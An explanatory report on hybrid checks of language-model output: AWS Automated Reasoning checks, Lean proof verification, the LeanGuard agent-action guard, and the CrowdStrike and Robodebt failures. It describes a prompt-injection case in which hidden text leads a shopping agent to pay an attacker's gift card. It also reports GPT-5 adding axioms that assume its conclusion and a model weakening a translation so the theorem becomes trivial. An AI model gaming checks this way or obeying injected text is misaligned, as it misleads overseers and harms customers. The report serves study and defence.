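AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that translation "may contain errors" and advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including how to convert units. The service also has several models translate the same text and uses the solver to compare their translations. An and colleagues write that the service uses three models and, by default, requires all of them to agree. If two models record the correct value, 42, and one records 6, the result is "translation ambiguous", but if all three record 6, the service reports full confidence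 in the wrong number.

The check can miss an error that no rule covers. A third customer returns a lamp after ten days. The chatbot correctly says that a refund is due, but adds that the money will arrive within 24 hours. The shop's policy does not mention payment times, so the rules have no variable for them. The check marks the refund claim Valid and leaves the invented promise unchecked. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake.

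The service lists the parts of an answer that it could not translate, so a programmer can check for them. But the sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* ranks untranslated text as the least serious result, below Valid. A shop that copied the code and looked only at the overall result would show the customer the 24-hour promise. The same guide warns that if a programmer forgets to label the text for checking, some kinds of request skip the check without an error message.

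### Formalizing, deciding and narrating

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide systems of this kind into three steps. A language model formalizes the question, a solver decides it, and a language model narrates the result to the user. Only the middle step carries a logical guarantee, so the final wording can contradict a correct verdict. Amazon's design avoids some of this risk because an approved answer reaches the customer in the same words that the service checked. AWS recommends checking every rewrite again.

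Formalization is harder to make reliable. A program can easily tell whether a formula is well formed, but a well-formed formula may not mean what the customer meant. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation methods, calls checking the meaning a "genuinely different and harder problem". Solvers can give rigorous feedback on part of the meaning, while language models can assess all of it but without a guarantee.

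Small models still translate sentences into formal logic poorly. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to translate sentences from a logic benchmark. After training, its first formula was equivalent to the reference 44% of the time, up from 16%. At least one of ten tries was equivalent in 55% of cases. A large model would presumably do better, but they report no score for one on this test.

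### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

Amazon launched the service in August 2025 with an AWS article titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which does not define verification accuracy. In November, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Most readers would take this to mean that the service recognises about 99 of every 100 correct answers.

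The published research supports a different statement. Bayless and colleagues report more than 99% "soundness", which is

1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all decisions).

An and colleagues measured soundness on a modified set of questions about policy documents. They tested 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve, running each three times for a total of 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved an answer in ten of these, so soundness was 99.4%.

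The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. It rejected the other 962 or left them undecided, and the paper does not report how many fell into each group. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The claim about detecting correct responses is therefore badly misleading on this test.

A check can score high on soundness without telling right answers from wrong ones. A program that never approved anything would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 99% if the chatbot was wrong only 1% of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers that were approved. They defend the trade-off by arguing that a false approval does more damage than a delay in a regulated industry, and that a company can rewrite an unapproved answer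 or pass it to a person.

Answers the service approves are more likely to be correct. It approved only 1.8% of the wrong answers in the test. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, but a third of the test answers were wrong, which is more than a company would accept from a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and the service performs as it did in the test. It would approve about 143 correct answers and one wrong one. The error rate among approved answers would be about 0.5%, compared with 4% without a check. The other 856 answers would need a rewrite or a member of staff, so the outcome for most customers would depend on that step.

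These rates are uncertain. Because the researchers ran each answer three times, the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four different answers. They also made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no, and they caution that real chatbots may err in other ways. Nobody had corrected the rules by hand before the test, so a customer who did so might get better results.

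Independent tests are hard to find. AWS employees wrote the paper with one co-author from outside the company, and other researchers cannot simply repeat the experiment because the modified test set is not public.

### Whether the logic beats a second language model

A company could skip the logic and ask another language model to judge each answer against the policy document. An and colleagues compared several methods on the same answers.

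| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| LINC, an earlier hybrid | 1 | 75 | 98.7% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge, with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |

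With a single translation, Amazon's check approved fewer correct answers than the judges did, and its approvals were right about as often as theirs. A single judge with extended reasoning approved nearly four times as many correct answers as Amazon's strictest setting, and its approvals were right almost as often.

The solver was more useful for comparing translations. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. A single judge without extended reasoning approved 35 wrong answers, and a panel of three approved 30. The panel may have helped less because judges can interpret a question differently and still reach the same verdict, so a vote hides their disagreement. If two models translate the question into different formulas, the solver can detect the difference.

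Logic also helps when rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, any discount carries a $10 fee, and there is a 10% tax. Without credits, a senior would pay $35.75 in the low season. The park sells $1 credits for 60 cents each, though using them caps the discount at 25%. Buying 15 credits lowers the total to $35.34, so a senior with $35.40 can get in. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted a chatbot's answer that the money was not enough.

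The researchers chose that example, and much stronger models have since appeared. Better models would improve both the translations and the judges, so it isn't clear which method would gain more. But a solver's verdict also comes with the rules that support it, which an auditor can check independently.

### Correcting the rules and rewriting the answers

The service can mistranslate the policy as well as an answer. An and colleagues tried the service on Ryanair's refund policy, which first says that passengers who do not travel get no refund if their flight operated, and lists exceptions later. The translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the result was Impossible. The service also returned the two conflicting rules, so a person could see what had gone wrong.

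Before the team spent several hours correcting the rules, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards it approved 20 of the correct answers, still fewer than half, and none of the wrong ones, for a soundness of 100%. That score is weak evidence because the team had used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and a check that approves 15% of wrong answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of 18.

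A language model can revise some of its unapproved answers so that the service approves them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision using the solver's feedback raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. The solver can describe one situation in which an answer is true and another in which it is false, and the model can then add the missing condition. But the service itself judged the revised answers, so the 46% does not show how many were right.

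Repeated attempts also give an error more chances to get through. If every new wrong answer had an independent 1.8% chance of approval, one would pass within ten attempts about 17% of the time. An and colleagues' test set included 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. After up to ten rewrites, Amazon's check had approved an answer to one of them, a panel of language-model judges had approved answers to nine, and three looser methods had approved answers to all 14. This kind of loop needs a strict check and should probably stop after a few tries.

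Some developers put the formal rules into the model's instructions instead of checking its answers afterwards. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial agent that works this way. The agent may make fewer errors, but without the check its answers are not guaranteed to follow the rules, because a language model can fail to follow its instructions.

### Reports on damaged medical devices

Sigloch and Benzmüller tested a different hybrid, HAIMEDA, which drafts reports on damaged medical devices for an expert witness in Germany. The expert must keep case files confidential and can't send them to a cloud service, so the system runs a small language model on a local computer. It makes several kinds of checks, which rely less on logic than the word "neurosymbolic" suggests.

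Before the model writes anything, the logical part applies rules to check whether the expert has supplied enough information. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. If the rule is not met, the system does not write that part of the report. In tests, this step detected every missing item.

After the model writes its text, a program finds dates, numbers and identifiers by their patterns and compares them with the source material. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but flags a serial number with one wrong character. The system scores ordinary sentences by how similar they are to the source.

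| What the system checks | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | Logic | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole sentences | Text similarity | 72% | 65% |

The exact comparison misses 17% of invented values. Sigloch and Benzmüller write that the results depend on how many formats the patterns cover. If no pattern recognises a string as a serial number, the program presumably never checks it.

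The researchers planted these errors themselves and ran each component 100 times. They also included correct statements, but their results table does not show how often HAIMEDA raised a false alarm. Amazon's check withholds approval from over 98% of wrong answers partly because it withholds approval from most answers. Without HAIMEDA's false-alarm rate, we can't tell which system better distinguishes correct statements from incorrect ones.

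The expert finished three reports with HAIMEDA about 30% faster than three without it. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long. The researchers did not measure whether the expert would keep checking as carefully after months of use.

### Why coverage limits the benefit

Let e be a model's error rate, c the coverage (the share of its errors that concern matters the rules address) and d the share of covered errors that the check detects. If the system removes each error it detects and adds no new ones, the error rate that remains is

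e(1 − cd).

The following figures are illustrative, and none of them comes from a real chatbot.

| Error rate before the check | Coverage | Detection | Error rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 99% | 2.02% |
| 4% | 50% | 100% | 2.00% |
| 4% | 80% | 99% | 0.83% |
| 4% | 80% | 83% | 1.34% |

Making detection perfect lowers the error rate by only 0.02 percentage points, while raising coverage from 50% to 80% lowers it by 1.19. A check that misses 17% of the errors it covers still leaves fewer errors than a perfect check with narrower coverage. A shop whose chatbot keeps inventing delivery times would therefore gain more from adding rules about delivery than from a better solver.

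Buyers can easily overestimate coverage. AWS gives customers a "coverage score", but it measures how much of the uploaded document the rules represent. The shop's three rules might get a perfect score because they express everything in its two-sentence policy, even though half of the chatbot's errors concerned delivery. To estimate c, the shop would have to collect the chatbot's mistakes and count how many involve a variable in the rules.

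Coverage is high where one document settles most questions, as with parental leave or refunds, but low where the answer depends on the outside world. Checking answers against company rules could not have detected a wrong birthday or a misread scan.

### Whether the remaining errors coincide

These results are all error rates for individual systems. Neither An and colleagues nor Sigloch and Benzmüller measured whether checked systems at different institutions fail on the same cases.

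Suppose two shops use different chatbots. Each chatbot gets 4% of questions wrong, including 2% that both get wrong. A check that removes only the unshared errors would halve each shop's error rate, but both shops would still be wrong together on 2% of questions. A check that removes only the shared errors would also halve each rate, and the shops would never be wrong together. The two checks would look equally good in a study that reported only error rates.

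There is some reason to expect the better outcome, because each company writes rules from its own documents. A misconception that several models learned from the web could therefore be checked against different rules at different companies. The survey of translation methods also mentions work in which models from different families made complementary errors when translating into logic, which is a reason to combine the models.

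But the check also introduces components that companies share. AWS supplies the models that translate the text, so its customers presumably rely on the same few. If those models tend to mistranslate "six weeks" as 6, they could make that error for a shop, an insurer and a hospital. Companies that adopted the same rules would also share any mistakes in them.

Amazon's results weakly suggest that such faults matter even within one check. With one translation, the service approved 4.8% of wrong answers. If three translations led to wrong approvals independently, all three would do so for about 0.01% of wrong answers. That is far less than one of the 558 in the test, but the service approved ten with three translations. The translations may have shared misreadings, or the policy rules they all use may have been wrong. Some questions may also be hard for every model, as in the Eckhardt–Lee account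 of software failures.

Researchers could measure the effect across institutions by giving the chatbots of several companies in one industry the same questions, with and without each company's check, and counting how often every chatbot showed the customer a wrong answer. They would also need to count the questions that every chatbot left unanswered. If checks like Amazon's fail to approve the same correct answers everywhere, a customer with an unusual case could get no automatic answer from any company.

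## Proof checkers in mathematics, software and agents' actions

Hybrid architectures have had their clearest success in mathematics. A language model can search for a proof by any method, however error-prone, because a small program then checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails.

### How Lean checks a proof

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A short statement in Lean looks like this:

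```
theorem even_add_two (n : Nat) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ m, n + 2 = 2 * m
```

The first bracket introduces a whole number n. The second is the assumption that n is even, meaning that there is (∃) some k for which n is twice k. The last line is the claim that n + 2 is also twice some number, m. In plain English, adding two to an even number gives an even number.

To prove this, a model has to name m and show that it works. If it proposes m = k + 1, then 2m is 2k + 2, which equals n + 2, so Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts the proof. If it proposes m = k + 2, then 2m is too high by two and the kernel rejects the proof. The outcome is the same whether the model reasoned carefully, guessed or copied the answer.

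The kernel also rejects mistakes that many models share. Even if every model treated the same false theorem as true, every proof that relied on it would fail. Invented references also do little damage, because a proof that cites a nonexistent theorem fails. An attacker can publish malicious code under a software package name that models have invented, but could not publish a false theorem under an invented name because the kernel would require a proof of it.

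*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, a June 2026 paper on tests of theorem-proving models, calls the proof checker's kernel a "trust boundary". In its account, the kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, and people have to validate everything else by other means, including the translation from English into that statement.

Until recently, such a check was impractical for most people because writing a formal proof was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). Language models now do most of that writing. Anthropic's full formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 drew little attention, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

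### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in roughly 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output while working on the problem. People didn't need to read all of this, which would have been impossible, because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the result into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

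Checking a proof takes far less computation than searching for one. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares Lean checkers, includes a 1.5-gigabyte test named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs (the Euler equations describe fluids without internal friction). In late November the official checker took about 11 minutes to process it. Of the 36 checkers on the site, 27 accepted the file, one wrongly rejected it, and eight declined it or ran out of time. Some of the checkers are variants of one another, so the 27 acceptances are not all independent confirmations.

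A person still has to read the statement. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public collection of the Lean files, describes it in words: for any positive viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. This is alternative C in the official description of the prize problem. The files also prove alternative D, a version for fluids whose motion repeats in space.

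An expert has to confirm that the Lean definitions of "smooth" and "solution" match the official description. It helps to have a version that the prover did not write. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* provides separate Lean statements of all four official alternatives, which reviewers can compare with OpenAI's.

Such comparisons matter because a prover can make a theorem easier without breaking any rule of logic. If someone adds the assumption that n is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about n, because anything follows from a contradiction. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned about inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem and wrote that every added axiom (a statement accepted without proof) makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

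*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting a major machine-checked proof. The statement must match a trusted version, the files must build cleanly, the proof must establish exactly that statement, and an independent kernel must accept it too.

### How well models translate into formal language

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, translate 150 randomly chosen competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof checker. They assessed the translations by hand and found only 38 (25.3%) perfect. Huang and Deng, who divided hybrid systems into formalizing, deciding and narrating, attribute this widely quoted figure to "a strong model" in their 2026 paper, but the result dates from May 2022.

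Isabelle would have detected some of the failures. In a separate example, Codex used an invented name for "linear function" as if Isabelle already defined the term. Missing or inconsistent assumptions, which appeared in 26 of the 150 translations, were harder to detect because a checker can accept a well-formed statement that has them.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are newer than Codex but no longer current. In each of 303 problems, the models were given premises in English and had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false. Most of the problems also allowed the answer "uncertain". The models had to write their own axioms, so they could have cheated by assuming what they were supposed to prove.

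When models wrote the translation and the proof together, they rarely cheated. Lean accepted 95–99% of the files when the models were free to choose their answer. The models reported uncertainty on 27–43% of problems, and when they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94–98% of the time. The researchers also told the models to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs, but both succeeded on 3–11% of problems, some of which were faulty.

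The results were worse when the researchers split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement, then had to prove the statement without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs (12%). In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it had assumed the conclusion. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the two stages.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the locked text, but some of its translations were already wrong. One problem had a premise about where somebody had won and a conclusion about the event at which they had won. The model translated the premise as if it named the event, after writing in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". Lean accepted the proof. Comparing the two stages can't detect this error, and a language model used as a judge also missed errors of this kind.

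Huang and Deng cite this study for its warning that a valid proof can rest on an unfaithful translation, and its finding that models tend to report failure rather than force an unfaithful proof. They leave out the results of splitting the task, where locking the translation before the proof came with less accurate answers. Those results matter to a company designing a hybrid, because locking the translation is an obvious safeguard.

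A later study got much better results on a narrower task. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One requires an alarm if a bolus (a single dose of fluid) is active and its volume exceeds 400 millilitres. The model received a fixed list of 85 variables, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes than the logic problems did. On its first attempt, it translated all 64 requirements into a form that the solver could process.

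To check the formulas' meaning, Hall and Eiers had the system translate them into English and back into logic. All 64 came back equivalent to the originals. For a pain-relief pump with 144 requirements, 135 came back equivalent at first and the rest did after one round of repairs. This shows that the translations are stable, but not that they are correct. If the model first translated "exceeds 400" as a formula meaning "at least 400", it would write "at least 400" in English and then produce the same wrong formula again.

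### Checking the translation

Comparing several translations can reveal that a requirement is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers sampled five translations of each dialysis requirement and used a solver to test whether they were equivalent. Twelve of the 64 requirements (19%) produced translations with different meanings. For a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, for example, one version allowed exactly 33°C and another did not. The solver identified 33°C as the temperature where the two versions differed, and the model rewrote the requirement to specify whether it was allowed.

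After the rewriting, the translations of all 12 agreed. A person still has to review the new wording, because the model may have settled the question the wrong way. Agreement among the five samples is also limited evidence, since one model produced them all.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, ask instead whether a translation errs on the safe side. Their example is the policy that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A model might translate this in several ways:

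- **Strict:** the two computers must exchange certificates, and the request must carry a signed payment token.
- **Medium:** the computers must exchange certificates.
- **Loose:** the request must include some valid credential.

A solver can prove that any request that meets the strict rule also meets the medium one, and that any that meets the medium rule also meets the loose one. A rule meant to block bad requests causes inconvenience if it is too strict and lets violations through if it is too loose.

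The method therefore starts with a strict version that a language model judges sufficient, and loosens it step by step. At each step, the model judges only whether the additional requests would still satisfy the policy. A mistaken "no" leaves the rule stricter than necessary, and only a mistaken "yes" can make it unsafe. Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is safe if the model never mistakenly answers "yes", which is a strong condition for a language model.

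In 20 cloud-security cases that experts reviewed, the method always chose a safe translation, though 20 cases are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. A majority vote among translations chose an unsafe one in five of the cases, which suggests that the translations shared misreadings. A model asked to pick the most consistent translation chose an unsafe one in two cases. In a further 152 cases, the researchers inspected only the results that another model had flagged and found three unsafe ones, so the true number may be higher.

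### Software with proofs

Software developers can prove that a program meets its specification, but someone has to write the specification. Huang and Deng describe a set of tests in which models often wrote correct code but specifications that did not capture the intended behavior.

A specification may also leave out part of the program. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes bugs in lean-zip, a program for compressed files with proofs in Lean. An automated tool found them by feeding the program deliberately malformed files. No specification covered the step that reads an archive, which used the size recorded in the file without checking it, so a malformed file could stop the program from working.

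The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the shared code that Lean programs need to run. A crafted 156-byte file could make the runtime write past the end of its allocated memory. The bug was not in the kernel, and the proofs about lean-zip remained valid. But it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, so a program could be vulnerable even if its proofs were correct.

A dispute over cryptographic software also concerned how much of the code the proofs covered. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libraries by Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified code. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both claims can be true because the libraries also contain unverified code, but a customer who installs a whole library is exposed to flaws in either part.

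### LeanGuard

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by issuing a refund or changing a booking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each proposed action against a policy written in Lean before the agent takes that action.

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item. Text that the agent reads contains an attacker's hidden instruction to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card, and the agent proposes to do so. LeanGuard denies the action because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer to confirm. Once the customer does, LeanGuard allows a corrected request.

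A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard allows an action only if at least one permit covers it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no information is missing. The rules can refer to earlier events, so they can depend on whether the agent has looked up an order before changing it.

The researchers proved in Lean that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy. The model writes none of the policy and none of the proofs, so a persuasive false sentence in its output does not count as evidence. But the guarantee depends on several things that the proof does not cover:

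- The policy must say what the company means. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them.
- The software that reports account data to LeanGuard must report it accurately.
- Every action that matters must pass through LeanGuard.
- The record of what the customer agreed to must be right, and turning a conversation into such a record is outside the proof.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and on a second benchmark of attacks in seven fields.

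| | No guard | LeanGuard, with reasons for denials |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Customer-service episodes that a judge model flagged | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Successful attacks through the user's request | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Successful attacks through text the agent reads | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed in the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In the customer-service tests, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 actions that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents carried out none. The zero is expected, because the same policy was used to define violations and to block them. By the judge model's count, violations fell by about a third. This figure is more informative because it covers the shop's or airline's full written policy, including parts that nobody translated into Lean. It is approximate, since the judge made mistakes.

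Successful attacks fell, but most harmless tasks that needed a change also failed, because the researchers' policy for that benchmark let agents read records but not change anything. Telecom tasks rarely needed a change, and there successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while harmless tasks succeeded about as often as before. A policy that permitted ordinary changes would probably let agents complete more tasks in other domains but stop fewer attacks.

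When agents were told why LeanGuard had denied an action, they later completed 9.1% of denied actions properly, compared with 5.5% when they were given no reason. Lean can also search for a permitted version of a denied action. In a replay of the tests, it found one for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong detail, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of two milliseconds. The live agents never received these corrections.

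LeanGuard checks an agent's actions but not its words, so it cannot stop the agent from giving harmful advice. In five types of medical attack, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, 21–37% of direct attempts still succeeded with the guard in place.

### Medical advice and news

Formal rules can cover parts of medicine. A hospital could require an alarm above a certain volume, or forbid an agent from ordering a drug if the patient has a recorded allergy to it. But someone who asks whether their chest pain is serious needs a judgement based on incomplete evidence, and no agreed set of axioms settles the answer. A checker could establish that the advice follows a written guideline, but not that the patient described the pain accurately or that the guideline suits this patient.

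News poses a different problem. "The minister resigned on Tuesday" is easy to translate into logic, but logic alone cannot establish that it happened. A checker could derive the sentence from an axiom that the minister resigned, but that would assume the conclusion, as GPT-5 did. It could also derive the sentence from a database of reports, but the answer would be only as reliable as the database. In both fields, coverage is low for many of the errors that matter most.

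### Faults in the checkers

All these guarantees depend on the checker being sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, people found two faults that could make Lean's kernel accept such a proof. One such fault is enough to make any statement provable.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already allowed cruder attacks. The bug did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

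The second fault was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this, but nobody had proved it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Lean and Nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted it.

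The proof exploited a gap in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that Nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one that a proof could exploit at the same time. Comparator gave no protection. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers released a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

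This case shows a limit of using two independent checkers. An attacker who knows of a bug in each can write one proof that triggers both. An honest proof is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both by accident, but calculations of joint failure assume that nobody chooses inputs to cause one. Lean's developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers.

Dozens of proof checkers now exist, and their quality varies. In late November, nine of the 36 checkers in Lean Kernel Arena accepted at least one of 97 invalid test proofs, though Lean's official kernel rejected them all. Some checkers also share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and so probably has some of the same bugs.

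In September another fault made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear valid. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers patched it in the first test release of version 4.34, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files use the second test release.

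Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof checkers have had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in the popular solver cvc5 that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. TBTL found and fixed it while testing its own verification software.

None of these accounts reports that a false proof misled people for long. The nearest case is the Collatz disproof, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The post also records a bet on whether a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. Models help both sides of the bet because they can find faults for developers to fix and for attackers to exploit.

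A kernel fault could affect mathematics, verified software and LeanGuard at once, since they all rely on Lean. But recovery is easier than it was for Anthropic's customers in August 2025, who could not recheck every answer they had received. Proofs stay on file, and anyone can run a corrected kernel over them. The official checker can get through even mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 34 minutes. But rechecking cannot reverse a payment an agent has already made. It also would not reveal a wrong definition in mathlib, and every project that used the definition would inherit the error.

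## Rule-based systems that failed everywhere at once

A fault in Lean could reach every project that depends on it, but so far people have caught such faults before they did much harm. Two failures that involved no language model give a better idea of the damage a shared rule can do, even when experts can read it. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in little more than an hour. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people without a lawful basis.

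### The file that crashed 8.5 million computers

Companies install CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the core of Windows and starts early when the computer boots, so a fault there can crash the machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small files of patterns to look for. These files contain settings rather than program code and are separate from the sensor's AI models.

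In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for attacks that abuse the way programs on one computer exchange messages. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the written definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every early pattern and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. By late April the company had released four patterns of the new type without trouble.

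On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file against the written definition, which specified 21 fields, and approved it. But the sensor on customers' computers had a list of only 20 values. When it tried to read a 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

The validator had compared two descriptions, and the one it relied on was wrong. A solver has the same weakness when it checks an answer against a mistranslated policy. Loading the file into a real sensor would have exposed the mismatch, but CrowdStrike ran its stress test only when it introduced a new type of pattern, not for each new pattern.

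CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Fortune (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took television broadcasts off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers.

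An airline and a hospital with nothing else in common therefore failed within the same hour. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during those 78 minutes. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but that setting did not apply to the pattern files, so this precaution did not protect them from the faulty update.

Recovery took much longer than correcting the file. Many crashed computers could not restart properly, so they could not download the corrected version. According to GeekWire, someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the bad file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days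 after the outage. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and did not resume normal operations until 25 July, while other airlines recovered sooner.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on the person's earnings in that fortnight. But the tax office holds earnings as totals reported by employers, often for a whole year. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details where necessary.

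Robodebt based debts on the mismatch alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described the method in a 2023 overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If a person did not explain the difference, the system divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported and treated that average as the person's actual income.

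An example with invented benefit rates shows the effect. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year at $2,000 each, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 with no earnings. They correctly receive $500 each time. The rule divides $26,000 by 26 and concludes that they earned $1,000 in every fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been

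500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50,

so the rule finds an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total. The person owes nothing.

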